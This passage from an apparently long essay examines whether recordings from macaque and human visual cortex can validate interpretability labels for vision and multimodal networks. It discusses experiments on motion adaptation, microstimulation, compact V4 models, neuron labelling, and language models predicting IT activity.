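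In a related test on ImageNet pictures at seven sizes, the networks did not all receive the same part of the picture. HMAX's input window is 322 pixels wide, and the others' is 224. At the largest size, HMAX's window covers half the area of a square picture, while the others' covers a quarter. The test on IT is more convincing because it used the original Majaj images.

### Position after motion

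Networks and IT can also diverge when the image stays the same and only what was seen before it changes. After someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left. Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University used this illusion, the motion aftereffect, to test whether IT encodes where an object is in the image or where it appears to be (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*).

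Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, saw an object for 100 milliseconds, and clicked where its centre had been. The macaques saw three seconds of stripes before each object while electrode arrays recorded from IT. From responses recorded *without* stripes, the researchers fitted weighted sums of the neurons' activity that predicted the object's position. They then applied the same weights to the responses recorded after the stripes. The shifts, in degrees of visual angle, were:

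| | After rightward motion | After leftward motion | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's clicks | 0.20 to the left | 0.13 to the right | 0.33 |
| Position read out from IT | 0.71 to the left | 0.14 to the right (not significant) | 0.84 |

A standard feedforward network gives the same output for the same image regardless of what came before it, so it cannot show this effect. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the responses of units in five object-recognition networks weaken during the stripes, at rates measured in IT neurons. The total difference never exceeded 0.002 degrees. They also tested two networks that process video. ConvRNN, which has recurrent connections, shifted by about 0.002 degrees in the wrong direction, and SlowFast, which recognises actions, shifted by 0.019 degrees in the right direction.

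The SlowFast result is probably not noise, since the average shift is about five standard errors from zero. The laboratory also named the network in the title of an earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (2024). But the shift is only about a seventeenth of the human one.

Yakubovskaya and colleagues produced the effect in ordinary networks by imposing a transformation that they had derived from how IT responses changed after the stripes. This shows that the networks' features can express such a shift, but it does not explain how the shift arises, because the transformation already contained it. Recordings from IT alone cannot show where the shift arises in the brain either. Earlier research links the motion aftereffect most closely to MT, a motion area outside the ventral stream, and IT might receive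 signals that have already shifted.

Object position could be read out more accurately from VGG-16 (correlation 0.84 for horizontal position) than from IT (about 0.60). A researcher who compared the two on ordinary images would call both signals "object position", but the network's signal represents position in the image, while IT's seems to represent perceived position. If so, the label is right for the network and slightly wrong for the brain. The evidence from IT is clear for only one direction of motion, so the experiment needs repeating.

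### Responses that change within a fraction of a second

IT responses also change while the brain is still processing an image. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found images that monkeys recognised but feedforward networks did not. Object identity could be decoded from IT activity about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images that both recognised easily, and feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly. One natural explanation is that recurrent connections within the ventral stream process hard images further.

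But very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent ones both predicted the late activity better. Running a recurrent network for ten steps gives the same result as running a feedforward network with ten copies of the same layers. The late activity is therefore evidence that the brain performs additional steps, but comparing the networks cannot show whether it reuses the same neurons for them. The timing and the known anatomy of the ventral stream make reuse likely.

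Some face neurons change what they respond to. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Doris Tsao and colleagues recorded from face patches in three macaques and found that the neurons at first respond to broad features such as roundness. After 100 milliseconds, they respond less to these and more to features specific to faces. A unit in a feedforward network has only one value per image, so a unit that matches such a neuron's average response over the whole period may match neither its early response nor its late one.

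Videos make these changes easier to study, because researchers can separate how an object looks from how it moves. *Appearance-free* videos keep the original's motion but remove its recognisable shapes and textures. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026), also from Kar's laboratory, tested how well static feedforward networks, recurrent networks and networks trained on video predicted IT responses to 300-millisecond videos. Some video networks predicted IT modestly better than the others. IT activity generalised from natural videos to appearance-free ones, but none of the classes of network did.

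*Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) extended the comparison to networks trained for segmentation (outlining the objects in a scene), for tracking the flow of motion, and for predicting how a scene will develop. The predictive networks came closest to IT and also generalised well when appearance changed. Most of the networks trained to recognise things in videos generalised poorly. No network reproduced the transition seen in IT, where early responses depended mainly on appearance and later ones encoded motion regardless of appearance.

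Some tests of dynamics have favoured the networks. *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History* (Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar, 2026) reports that video networks qualitatively approximate how IT encodes a stimulus's duration, an encoding that also depends on what came before. *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* (Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar) reports that several video networks, like people, recognise objects better when the objects move. Artificial networks may still be capable of IT's dynamics, and the success of the predictive networks suggests that a different training objective could close part of the gap.

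### Stimulation chosen by a model

All these experiments change what the animal sees. To find out whether the brain uses a feature, researchers have to change the neural activity itself. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) silenced small regions of IT, which impaired some object judgments more than others. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) instead added activity with weak electric currents and used a network to choose where to apply them.

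They needed a topographic network, whose units have positions on a sheet, because current spreads to neighbouring tissue. First they showed 4,000 computer-generated images to two macaques with electrode arrays in IT. Then, to pair every electrode with a place in the network, they moved a simulated array across the network's deepest layer until the simulated electrodes responded as much like the real ones as possible.

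Next they simulated the current. A unit at distance d from the electrode changes its activity by

Δr = min(r₀ + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ)

where r₀ is a baseline of 30 spikes per second, f is the pulse rate, γ converts pulses into extra spikes, and r_max is a limit of 200 spikes per second. The distance λ, at which the effect has fallen to 37 per cent, grows with the current.

For each site, an image generator produced sequences of seven images along which the site's response should rise steadily. The monkey saw one image from a sequence and chose which of the two end images looked more similar to it. Mehrer and colleagues simulated this task in the network with and without current. They picked the site and sequence pairs with the largest predicted change in choices, then tested those in the monkeys, mixing trials with real and sham stimulation.

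In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted effects tended to have larger real ones (correlation 0.53 across both monkeys). But on average, stimulation did not significantly shift the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. Both can be true because correlation doesn't depend on the average shift. For example, predicted shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with real shifts of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average zero.

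The second experiment had more candidate sites but included only one monkey, since the other's implant was failing. This time stimulation did shift choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the predictions no longer correlated with the size of the effects (correlation 0.09). Neither experiment therefore showed both results. Mehrer and colleagues also had no time to stimulate randomly chosen sites, so nobody knows whether the sites the network chose were better than random ones.

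Even a clear success would mainly support the claim that activity near the electrode influences the monkey's judgment along that sequence of images. It would not show that the network's decisions depend on the matching units. Researchers could disable a patch of a topographic network and silence the matching patch of IT. If the network and the monkey then confused the same objects, this would be better evidence of a shared computation than any score based on recordings alone.

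The current also affects every neuron near the electrode, regardless of what the neuron responds to. Stimulating a face-selective region made a human patient see illusory faces on whatever he was looking at. This is strong evidence that the region contributes to seeing faces, but it does not show which neurons caused the illusion or how they detect a face.

### A circuit small enough to read

Researchers can also try to infer a mechanism from a model that predicts a neuron well, if the model is small enough. Cowley and colleagues did this for V4 in 2026. They began with a model of about 60 million parameters, trained directly on recordings from macaque V4. It predicted the neurons considerably better than networks trained to recognise objects. For each neuron, they then trained a much smaller network to imitate the large model and removed the parts it didn't need. The compact models had roughly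 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model, and predicted the neurons about as well.

Cowley and colleagues also recorded V4 responses to images synthesised from the compact models, and the neurons' preferences agreed with the models'. The compact models had similar filters in their early stages and differed mainly in a later step that combines the filters' outputs, so this step determines what each model responds to. Cowley and colleagues traced this step in a model that responds to dots and found a short series of simple computations.

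This circuit certainly describes the compact model, because anyone can check each step against the weights. It is less clear that it describes the large model, because the compact model learned to reproduce the large model's outputs without being required to compute them in the same way. The large model may likewise compute its outputs differently from the neuron, since it learned only from the neuron's responses.

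For example, a model could detect a dot by subtracting the brightness around a spot from the brightness inside it, or by adding up curved edges arranged in a circle. A thin ring would distinguish these methods, because it has the edges but not the bright centre. If the neuron and the compact model respond alike to rings and to other images chosen to distinguish such methods, fewer circuits remain possible, though pairs like P and Q would still be among them.

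The compact model makes it much more practical to narrow the range further. Its intermediate steps predict what neurons in V1 and V2 respond to, and experimenters can look for such neurons and silence them. They could also compress the large model several times from different random starting weights. If equally accurate compact models contained different dot circuits, the recordings would not determine the circuit. If the same circuit kept appearing, it would be a stronger hypothesis about the neuron, although compression might favour it just because it is small.

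### Shared tasks as an explanation

Some researchers think that requiring a network to match the brain's mechanism in detail overlooks what networks can explain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a difficult problem has few workable solutions. On their view, if a brain and a network both have to solve the same difficult problem, their agreement is no accident, and the network helps explain *why* the brain is as it is.

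Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) make a related case in *Using artificial neural networks to ask "why" questions of minds and brains*. Researchers can train networks on different tasks and see which of them develop a property that people have. For example, people find faces much harder to recognise upside down, and the effect is larger for faces than for most other objects. Networks trained to recognise faces also show this effect, but networks trained only to recognise objects do not. This suggests that the effect results from learning to tell faces apart, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the network processing faces through the same steps as the brain.

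This defence fits much of the evidence. It would explain why networks with different architectures converge on some of the same features, and why Mineault treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge. The failures on size, adaptation and motion need not refute it, since most of the networks were trained on still photographs rather than moving scenes. The better results of predictive networks are consistent with this explanation.

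But if researchers attribute every failure to the network having had the wrong task, no result could count against the defence. To make the defence testable, they would have to specify a task in advance and predict that any network that masters it will show, say, the transition from appearance to motion.

If a shared task explains the agreement, as this defence holds, we should expect agreement whether or not the intermediate steps are the same, so it is little evidence that they are. Cao and Yamins still regard mechanism as relevant. In the first part of their work, they argue that a network can describe the brain's mechanism at a suitable level of abstraction, provided that the mapping between the network and the brain follows the same principles as a mapping between two animals.

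At that level, P and Q might count as one mechanism that selects the larger of two signals. That may be all a neuroscientist wants to know about a face neuron. Someone who plans to edit a network needs more detail, because removing the bracketed steps makes P respond only to small faces, while Q still responds to both sizes.

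## Whether the brain is understood well enough to serve as a standard

The fourth premise of the argument from brain alignment is that neuroscientists know what the neurons represent. An answer key for a network's features would need correct labels, but recordings contain only firing rates. Neuroscientists add the labels, much as interpretability researchers label units.

### Responses and labels

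Suppose a neural site in IT fires 80 spikes per second when a monkey sees a portrait and 12 when it sees a clock. Experimenters can reduce the noise in these measurements by repeating the images. The claim that the site represents faces is an interpretation of the measurements. It predicts how the site would respond to every image the monkey wasn't shown, and it usually implies that later stages of the brain treat the site's activity as a sign that a face is present.

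Such interpretations can be wrong in the same ways as labels on model units. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) gives the example of an IT neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Experimenters who had shown it only animals might have called it a centipede neuron.

Showing more pictures helps, but slowly. If a neuron does not respond to any of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures without faces, one can be 95 per cent confident that it responds to no more than about 0.3 per cent of such pictures. It could still respond to about 3,000 pictures in a collection of a million.

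Many comparisons between networks and brains don't depend on how neurons are labeled. Neural predictivity and parametric control both compare predicted responses with measured ones. A neuron's label matters when someone uses it to confirm the label of a model unit.

### Neurons with two features

Neuroscientists are still revising their accounts of what ventral stream neurons respond to, even in the earlier areas. The traditional account treats a neuron as a detector that fires when its preferred feature appears and otherwise stays mostly silent. Recent recordings from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in macaque V4 suggest that this account describes only some neurons.

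The experimenters showed between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session and fitted an encoding model to each neuron. They used the models to search 1.2 million photographs for those that should excite each neuron most and least. Many neurons in both areas fired steadily even when the screen was grey, and images pushed their firing above or below this baseline. The images that suppressed such a neuron resembled one another, as did the images that excited it. This held for all 168 V4 neurons of this kind whose responses the models predicted well enough. One feature therefore excites the neuron and another suppresses it, and the two features have no obvious relation.

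Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second at baseline, a curved contour adds 20, and a dotted texture subtracts 8. Researchers who looked only at the images that excite the neuron most would label it a curve detector and expect 30 spikes per second for any suitable curve, but it would fire 22 for a curve on a dotted surface. A network unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative could match the neuron's response to curves and still fail to reproduce the suppression caused by the texture.

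Most of this evidence is model predictions, but the experimenters checked them against real responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. The image with the lowest predicted response usually drove these neurons below their baseline. For V4, a second model with a different architecture agreed with the first about which images excite and suppress each neuron. Another team found the same two-sided pattern in V4 using electrode arrays.

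### Local motifs in posterior IT

Wang and Ponce studied V1, V4 and posterior IT by using neurons' firing rates to guide two image generators. DeePSim tends to produce textures without recognisable objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. In each session, a macaque saw images from both generators, each for 100 milliseconds. Each image's score was the firing rate it evoked at one neural site, and a search algorithm used the scores to propose the next batch, without an encoding model to predict the responses.

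They counted a search as successful if the site's firing rose significantly above its starting level. The numbers of successful searches in 154 sessions were:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, images from the two generators also evoked almost the same firing rates when both searches succeeded. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. With only the object generator, a researcher might have labelled the site "bird". Wang and Ponce suggest that it responded to a curved edge found in both the surface and the bird's neck. They conclude that many posterior IT neurons respond to local motifs shared by different objects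 and textures rather than to whole objects.

The comparison of the two generators supports this conclusion better than the similarity measurements do. To find which part of an image mattered to a site, Wang and Ponce predicted the site's responses from AlexNet's features at each location. The resulting maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 within the same site and about zero across different sites. Similarity measured with a robust ResNet-50 was 0.414 for the paired images and 0.397 for unrelated pairs. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and some sites may respond to two unrelated things. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so the contrast between texture and objects may not explain every difference in the table.

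The best description of a posterior IT site can depend on when one measures its response. Images from the texture generator evoked more activity between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while images from the object generator evoked more from 110 milliseconds on.

The shape of a neuron's response curve can also depend on where in the space of images it is measured. Wang and Ponce searched an object generator for images that raised a neuron's firing, then changed the final image step by step along many directions. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52 per cent of the significant response curves were bell-shaped and 12 per cent rose or fell steadily. After weaker searches, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. A steady rise may therefore be one side of a peak that the experiment never reached. Interpretability researchers usually describe a feature as a direction along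 which more of something means more activity, but for a neuron with a peak this holds only until the peak is reached.

### Interpreting neurons through networks

Both lines of research used vision networks to work out what the neurons respond to. If researchers then use the results to validate a vision network, they may be testing it against assumptions that came from the network itself.

Suppose researchers use Model D, which predicts a face-shape neuron well on photographs but detects only skin-like texture, to find the neuron's preferred images. The images show skin, so they label the neuron "skin texture". Another team gives a unit in a similar network the same label and cites the neuron as confirmation. The labels agree, but both teams are wrong about the neuron, which responds to face shape.

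Comparing a unit in a vision model with the images that maximise an encoding model's prediction of a neuron's response tests whether the unit resembles the encoding model. It tests whether the unit resembles the neuron only to the extent that the encoding model accurately predicts the neuron's responses to images outside the set used to fit it.

This problem is worst when nobody shows the chosen images to the animal, and when the network under test resembles the one that supplied the label. A second network is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. If two networks each mislabel one neuron in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one neuron in a hundred. But if both confuse faces with skin for the same reason, their agreement doesn't reduce the risk. Networks trained on similar photographs share many features, so a second network probably reduces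 the risk, but by less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

The choice of which neurons to analyse can also introduce a less visible form of circularity. The study of two-feature neurons analysed only those whose responses its models predicted with a correlation above 0.4, which excluded 2 per cent of the neurons in V1 but 48 per cent in V4. The exclusion was reasonable, since little can be learned about a neuron from a model that predicts it poorly. But the resulting account of V4 describes only the neurons that networks can predict, so networks may well match that account better than they match V4 as a whole.

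New recordings avoid this circularity if they could have contradicted the network. The Kempner Institute reports that in the parametric control experiments, networks that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity differed in accuracy once monkeys saw the images. With only the synthesised images, the researchers would have had several incompatible descriptions of the same neurons and no way to choose between them. Wang and Ponce's searches avoid the problem differently, by keeping an image only if the neuron itself responded to it. The generators still limited which images were available, which is a good reason for using two.

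New recordings test how neurons respond to images, but someone still has to describe what the successful images have in common. Wang and Ponce used AlexNet to locate the important part of an image, so this step again relied on a network. Hand-made images that vary one property at a time, such as a curve with and without dots behind it, would test the description without one.

### A microprocessor as a test case

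Neuroscientists' methods might give misleading answers even when no network is involved, and there is no independent way to check those answers in the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried common methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, and treated the transistors as if they were neurons.

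First they looked for tuning. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as a neuron's firing depends on an edge's angle. These transistors carry out general-purpose operations, and the correlation with brightness is a side effect of how the games use them. A neuroscientist might still have concluded from it that the transistors represent brightness.

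Jonas and Kording then disabled one transistor at a time. Nearly half of these lesions had no effect on any game, nearly half stopped all three games, and the few hundred others affected only some of them. A lesion that stops Donkey Kong but not every game supports a correct dependence claim, since Donkey Kong does fail without that transistor. It also suggests a false feature claim, that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, when no part of the chip is.

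A microprocessor has far fewer parts than the cortex, most of them do one exact job, and damage to a single part often stops it from working, whereas brains usually tolerate the loss of a neuron. Methods that fail on the chip might work better on the brain. But the experiment shows that standard methods can produce normal-looking results and still give a wrong account of the system, so results that resemble ordinary neuroscience are not evidence that the account is right.

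Artificial networks are a closer test case, and Han and colleagues used them in model-recovery tests. Researchers could test labels in a similar way by compiling a known program into a network, recording from a few hundred of its units with realistic noise, and checking whether neuroscientists' usual procedures recover the features the program uses.

### Face and place areas as known answers

The response preferences of some brain regions are fairly well established. Kanwisher and colleagues described the fusiform face area in 1997 by comparing its fMRI responses to faces and other objects. Epstein and Kanwisher described the parahippocampal place area, which prefers scenes, in 1998. Neither result relied on a modern vision network. Later evidence of other kinds supports the face finding, including single-neuron recordings from face regions in macaques and the illusory faces that a patient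 saw during electrical stimulation.

An interpretability method can therefore be tested on a model of these areas. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested feature visualisation this way in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. The method changes an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of a network. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points across the human cortex. Its visual features come from the video network V-JEPA 2. It was trained without labels saying that one region prefers faces and another scenes.

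Bladon and Bent chose seven regions and started from random images. For each region, they adjusted an image over 3,000 steps to increase

mean prediction in the region − mean prediction in the rest of the cortex

with a small penalty that discouraged very fine patterns. Subtracting the second term favours images that activate the chosen region more than others. They used no image generator that could have supplied a face by itself. They repeated the procedure five times per region.

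All five images for the face area contained eyes, noses or the outline of a mouth. From V1 to V4, the patterns grew larger and more organised. For MT, the motion area, the images showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the procedure used only still images. The images for the place area consisted of parallel straight lines. Bladon and Bent decline to call these images scenes, although straight lines are common in rooms and buildings.

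The face result is evidence that both the model and the method work, because a failure of either would probably have produced a different result. The place result is harder to interpret. TRIBE v2 may predict the place area's response from straight lines, in which case the method correctly exposed a shortcut in the model. Or the model may contain a good scene feature that the method failed to display. Testing the model on photographs of landscapes without straight lines would help distinguish these explanations.

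A successful visualisation may not fully describe what the model responds to. The best face image had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the one photograph of a face that Bladon and Bent tried, so the model responds to something in the image beyond what makes it look like a face. No one has viewed these images in a scanner, so the results apply to TRIBE v2 and not to the cortex.

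The people who judged the images also knew which region each one belonged to, and Bladon and Bent replaced one image in their main figure with the clearest face they had ever obtained. A blind test would be more convincing. Someone who didn't know the targets would match seven images to the seven regions, and a random guess would get them all right only once in 5,040 attempts. A harder test could use finer details about the regions, such as the face area's roughly equal response to human and animal faces.

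### How thermometers earned trust

Known cases like the face area are rare, and nobody has independently established the labels that most need checking. Anyone trying to measure something for the first time is in a similar position. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, cite Hasok Chang's history of temperature (2004) to show how complicated measurement is.

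Checking whether the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the true temperatures, which requires a thermometer that has already been checked. Scientists resolved this circularity in stages. People could feel large differences between hot and cold, and simple instruments that agreed with these sensations could show differences too small to feel. Using these instruments, scientists found that melting ice and boiling water stay at nearly constant temperatures under suitable conditions, which gave them two fixed points for a scale.

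Scientists still had to decide which fluid to trust between and beyond the fixed points. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type that differed in ways that should not have affected their readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a standard for high temperatures without knowing the true temperature of anything he measured.

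Researchers can apply the same test to methods for labelling neurons and units by changing the random starting point, the image generator or the network and checking whether the label stays the same. The label "bird" would have failed this test in posterior IT, because the texture generator produced no bird. Researchers can also require any method to reproduce well-established results, such as the face area's preference for faces or V1 neurons' preference for edges at particular angles.

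Passing is only a minimum requirement, since all air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. Physicists gained more confidence when a theory of heat explained what the instruments were measuring and how far their readings deviated from it. Neuroscience has no comparable theory of what a neuron represents. Temperature is also a single quantity, whereas a neuron could have several accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. The comparison with thermometry therefore suggests that labels can improve gradually without a ready-made standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the methods will converge on one answer.

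### Does prediction bring understanding?

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether better predictive models will lead to the missing understanding of the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains that year. These are large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data, and their developers expect them to keep improving as language models did. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

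The first question has divided other neuroscientists too. In a debate described in the Center for Mind, Brain, and Culture's *To Predict or To Explain*, Apurva Ratan Murty defends prediction as the only reliable test of scientific understanding. Jared Medina replies that models without a causal account people can understand amount to curve-fitting. Zador (2026), in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, compares the situation to epicycles, the circles upon circles astronomers used to predict the planets' positions for a thousand years. The essay also describes a network that learned to predict simulated orbits without learning the laws behind them.

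Grujičić and Illari take a position in between. They accept that the V4 synthesis experiments improved prediction and control. They compare these experiments with work by Sexton and Love, who fed brain activity into a layer of a network and let the network continue its task. In their view, the two approaches assign operations to parts of the brain in contradictory ways, so neither has yet explained how the brain recognises objects. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* recommends that researchers first define "explanation" and specify which aspect of the system a model is meant to explain. This may resolve some of the disagreement, since a model could explain why face neurons exist without explaining how they detect a face.

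The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain functions. In most IT experiments, though, a monkey keeps its eyes still while pictures flash on a screen. If IT neurons respond differently when an animal moves around and handles objects, labels based on flashed pictures are incomplete, and a foundation model trained on the same recordings would have the same gap.

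A foundation model that predicted every IT response perfectly would be very useful, because researchers could show it millions of images and switch off any part of it, neither of which they can do with a monkey. But it would predict only the responses, not what the neurons represent. To find that out, researchers would use feature visualisation, sparse autoencoders and similar tools. They could check these tools on face areas and other established cases, but for all other neurons they would depend on the same interpretability methods that the recordings were meant to validate.

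## What the neural evidence can say about multimodal frontier models

The last premise of the argument from brain alignment is that the findings from the tested networks apply to frontier models that also read text. Recordings from the ventral stream can provide evidence about such a model only where it does something the ventral stream also does.

### The part that sees

Many models that answer questions about pictures join two networks, an image encoder and a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one such model, the open model LLaVA, as its example. LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP produces a list of numbers for each patch of a picture, and a projection converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the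 converted lists together with the user's question and writes an answer.

The image encoder does much the same job as the ventral stream. It turns a picture into features, and the question doesn't influence them. The language model has no counterpart in the ventral stream. It relates the picture to the question, draws on what it learned from text, and chooses the words of the answer. Recordings from the ventral stream can therefore at best validate the encoder's features, and those features may not affect the answer.

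How useful an encoder's features are depends on the language model that receives them. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests 70 encoders with three language models, in all 210 combinations. Encoders trained on both text and images took most of the top places, but no encoder was best for all three language models. A face feature could matter a great deal in one multimodal model and very little in another that uses the same encoder.

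Some models have no separate vision encoder and process image patches and words together from the first layer. These models have no obvious part to compare with the ventral stream. Companies often don't disclose which design they use.

### Which models anyone has compared with IT

Gokce and colleagues come closest to testing a current multimodal model against macaque IT. They report that the open model Qwen3-VL 2B scored close to an adversarially trained image classifier. CLIP reached similar alignment, as did the DINO networks, which learn without text, despite large differences in size and training data. Learning from text seems to have made little difference to how well these networks predict the ventral stream. But Gokce and colleagues tested them as vision networks, so the scores don't measure how a model processes a question.

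Other recent comparisons use human data. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2026) reports that vision-language encoders match human brain activity better than newer models that generate text. For some models, the match depended heavily on the context the experimenters supplied with each concept. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) compares large vision-language models with EEG recordings, which cannot isolate signals from the human counterpart of IT.

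No published study compares the internal activity of closed frontier models with recordings from IT, and outsiders cannot make the comparison because they have no access to that activity. The companies could do it themselves, since the main macaque datasets are public, and they could publish the scores without releasing the weights. Results from open models suggest that a good score would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about the features that distinguish a frontier model from an image classifier.

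One closed model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, has been used as a tool in this research. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used an encoding model to find the photographs that should excite or suppress each of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. Gemini then described what each set of photographs had in common. New images generated from the descriptions drove more than 96 per cent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 10 per cent for random photographs.

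Checking the images a label produces is a stricter test than asking whether the label sounds right, because a wrong description would usually produce the wrong images. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for almost all V4 neurons but only 56 per cent of V1 neurons, perhaps because language has few words for the simple patterns V1 neurons respond to. But researchers could not safely use these labels to validate Gemini's own features, because the labels may contain Gemini's mistakes.

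### Text-only models that predict monkey neurons

The most obvious difference between a multimodal model and a monkey's ventral stream is that the model also processes text. Yet networks trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex from captions of the pictures people saw. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that language shapes human visual cortex. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested that inference on monkeys, which have no language.

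Conwell and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs that both the human and macaque subjects had seen. The human data were fMRI scans of four people. The macaque data came from electrode arrays in six animals, with 394 recording sites in the IT of five and 34 in the V1 of the sixth. The models were 13 vision networks trained without labels or text, 16 language models, and ten multimodal networks (image encoders trained with captions, such as CLIP). The vision and multimodal networks received the photographs. The language models received five human-written captions per photograph, and they averaged the resulting activity.

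They fitted a ridge regression for each recording site or small cube of brain tissue on 500 of the photographs and tested it on the other 500. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured responses, averaged over the models of each kind:

| | Vision | Language | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
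| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

In macaque IT, the language models reached about three quarters of the vision networks' score. Training with captions gave the multimodal networks no advantage. The language models did much worse in early visual cortex, so flexible regression alone does not explain their success in IT.

Language models predict the visual cortex of monkeys, which have no language, similarly well to that of humans. Conwell and colleagues therefore argue that a language model's ability to predict human visual cortex is not evidence that language has reshaped vision, an argument they call the "monkey razor". They suggest that language models and visual cortex both reflect the statistics of the visual world, which people describe when they write.

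The razor removes one argument for an influence of language on human vision, but it cannot rule out such an influence, because the same score could have different causes in the two species. Conwell and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an effect found in both species cannot be due to language.

Part of the language models' success comes from the captions, because the people who wrote them had already recognised what was in each picture. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a picture shows a face, and half the pictures do. If the captions mention a person for 90 per cent of the pictures with faces and 10 per cent of the others, then mention of a person has a correlation of 0.8 with the neuron's response. A language model can pass this information on without being able to detect a face in an image.

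The experiment's most important consequence for interpretability is that predicting IT doesn't show that a layer computes anything the way IT does, because a layer can predict IT fairly well even in a network with no visual processing. This problem is acute for the later layers of a multimodal model, where the activity may amount to a description of the picture. Researchers who find that such a layer predicts IT should check how much better it does than a text-only model given good captions.

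### What is left over in humans

The gap between the language models and the vision networks was smaller in humans (0.033 in high-level visual cortex) than in macaques (0.103 in IT). This difference might reflect human language, but the recordings also differed. fMRI adds up activity over several seconds, including feedback from other areas, whereas the main macaque analysis covers only the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and IT neurons typically take about 90 milliseconds to start responding.

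Conwell and colleagues tracked activity in two of the monkeys for half a second to test whether timing mattered. The vision networks' advantage stayed about the same from 100 to 350 milliseconds, and the scores of both kinds of model rose and fell together. Later activity in IT was therefore no more language-like than early activity. Other differences remain, such as the monkeys' limited experience of varied scenes.

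They also divided up the variance in human high-level visual cortex, using macaque IT, the best vision network and the best language model as predictors. The share that only the language model explains is

unique share of language = R²(macaque + vision + language) − R²(macaque + vision)

where R² is the share of variance that a set of predictors explains. Of everything the three predictors explained together, 67 per cent was common to macaque IT and at least one of the models. The vision network alone accounted for 18.4 per cent and the language model alone for 14.6 per cent. Conwell and colleagues conclude that language is not what separates the species, since it should then have explained more of the human remainder than vision did.

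That conclusion does not rule out a smaller role for language. The 18.4 per cent may be visual information that the 394 recording sites missed, and the 14.6 per cent could still reflect language. When Conwell and colleagues reversed the analysis and predicted macaque IT from human cortex and the two models, language's unique share was about zero. An influence of language on part of human visual cortex could explain this contrast, but so could the amount of data, because nearly 30,000 cubes of human tissue leave a language model less to add than 394 recording sites do.

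Unique shares are fragile in any case. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, measured how much vision adds to a prediction from text in two people:

contribution of vision = r(vision + text) − r(text)

In scene-selective areas, vision's measured contribution depended on the text used, even with the same pictures, brain data and vision network. Nadolskis and colleagues found that vision contributed slightly more with one short caption than with a long narrative description, by 0.012 in one person and 0.015 in the other. When they replaced the single caption with four, which together were about as long as a narrative, vision contributed less with captions than with the narrative, by 0.031 and 0.023. The first result therefore may not mean that narratives capture more of what these areas represent.

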